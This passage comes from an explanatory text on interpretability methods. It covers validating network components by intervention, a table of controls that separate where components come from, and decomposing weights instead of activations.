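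The CoinRun edits are a good example to follow for step 5. The factorisation used attributions to the network's estimate of success, while the test counted how the player actually died. For an image classifier, one could paint over a dog's ears and check whether the "ear" component weakens, then remove that component and check whether the network makes the same mistakes as it does on the painted image. Steering a language model is also an intervention, but trying many steering strengths on the test texts and choosing the best would spoil the test.

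These steps separate the possible origins of a component:

| What one changes | If the components stay the same | If they change |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | The data and the objective largely determine them | Other components fit about as well |
| Weights, from trained to random | They come from the inputs or the architecture | They depend on training |
| Sample of inputs | They don't depend on one sample | They describe that sample |
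| Objective | They are robust to the choice | They depend partly on what the user asked for |

A component can change with the objective and still be valid, because asking what causes the present output should give a different answer from asking what the layer detects. But if the component also changes with the random initialisation, the user can attribute a difference to the objective only after comparing many runs.

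### Decomposing the weights instead

A more radical response to the argument is to decompose the network's parameters instead of its activations. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of simple parts and looks for a split in which the network needs only a few parts on any one input. Since the parts add up to the network's weights, they belong to the network in a way that components of activations may not. But many splits are possible, so the result still depends on how one measures simplicity, and one still needs inputs to find out what a part does. The problem is also much larger, since a fully connected layer between two sets of 1,000 neurons has a million weights but produces only 1,000 activations per input.
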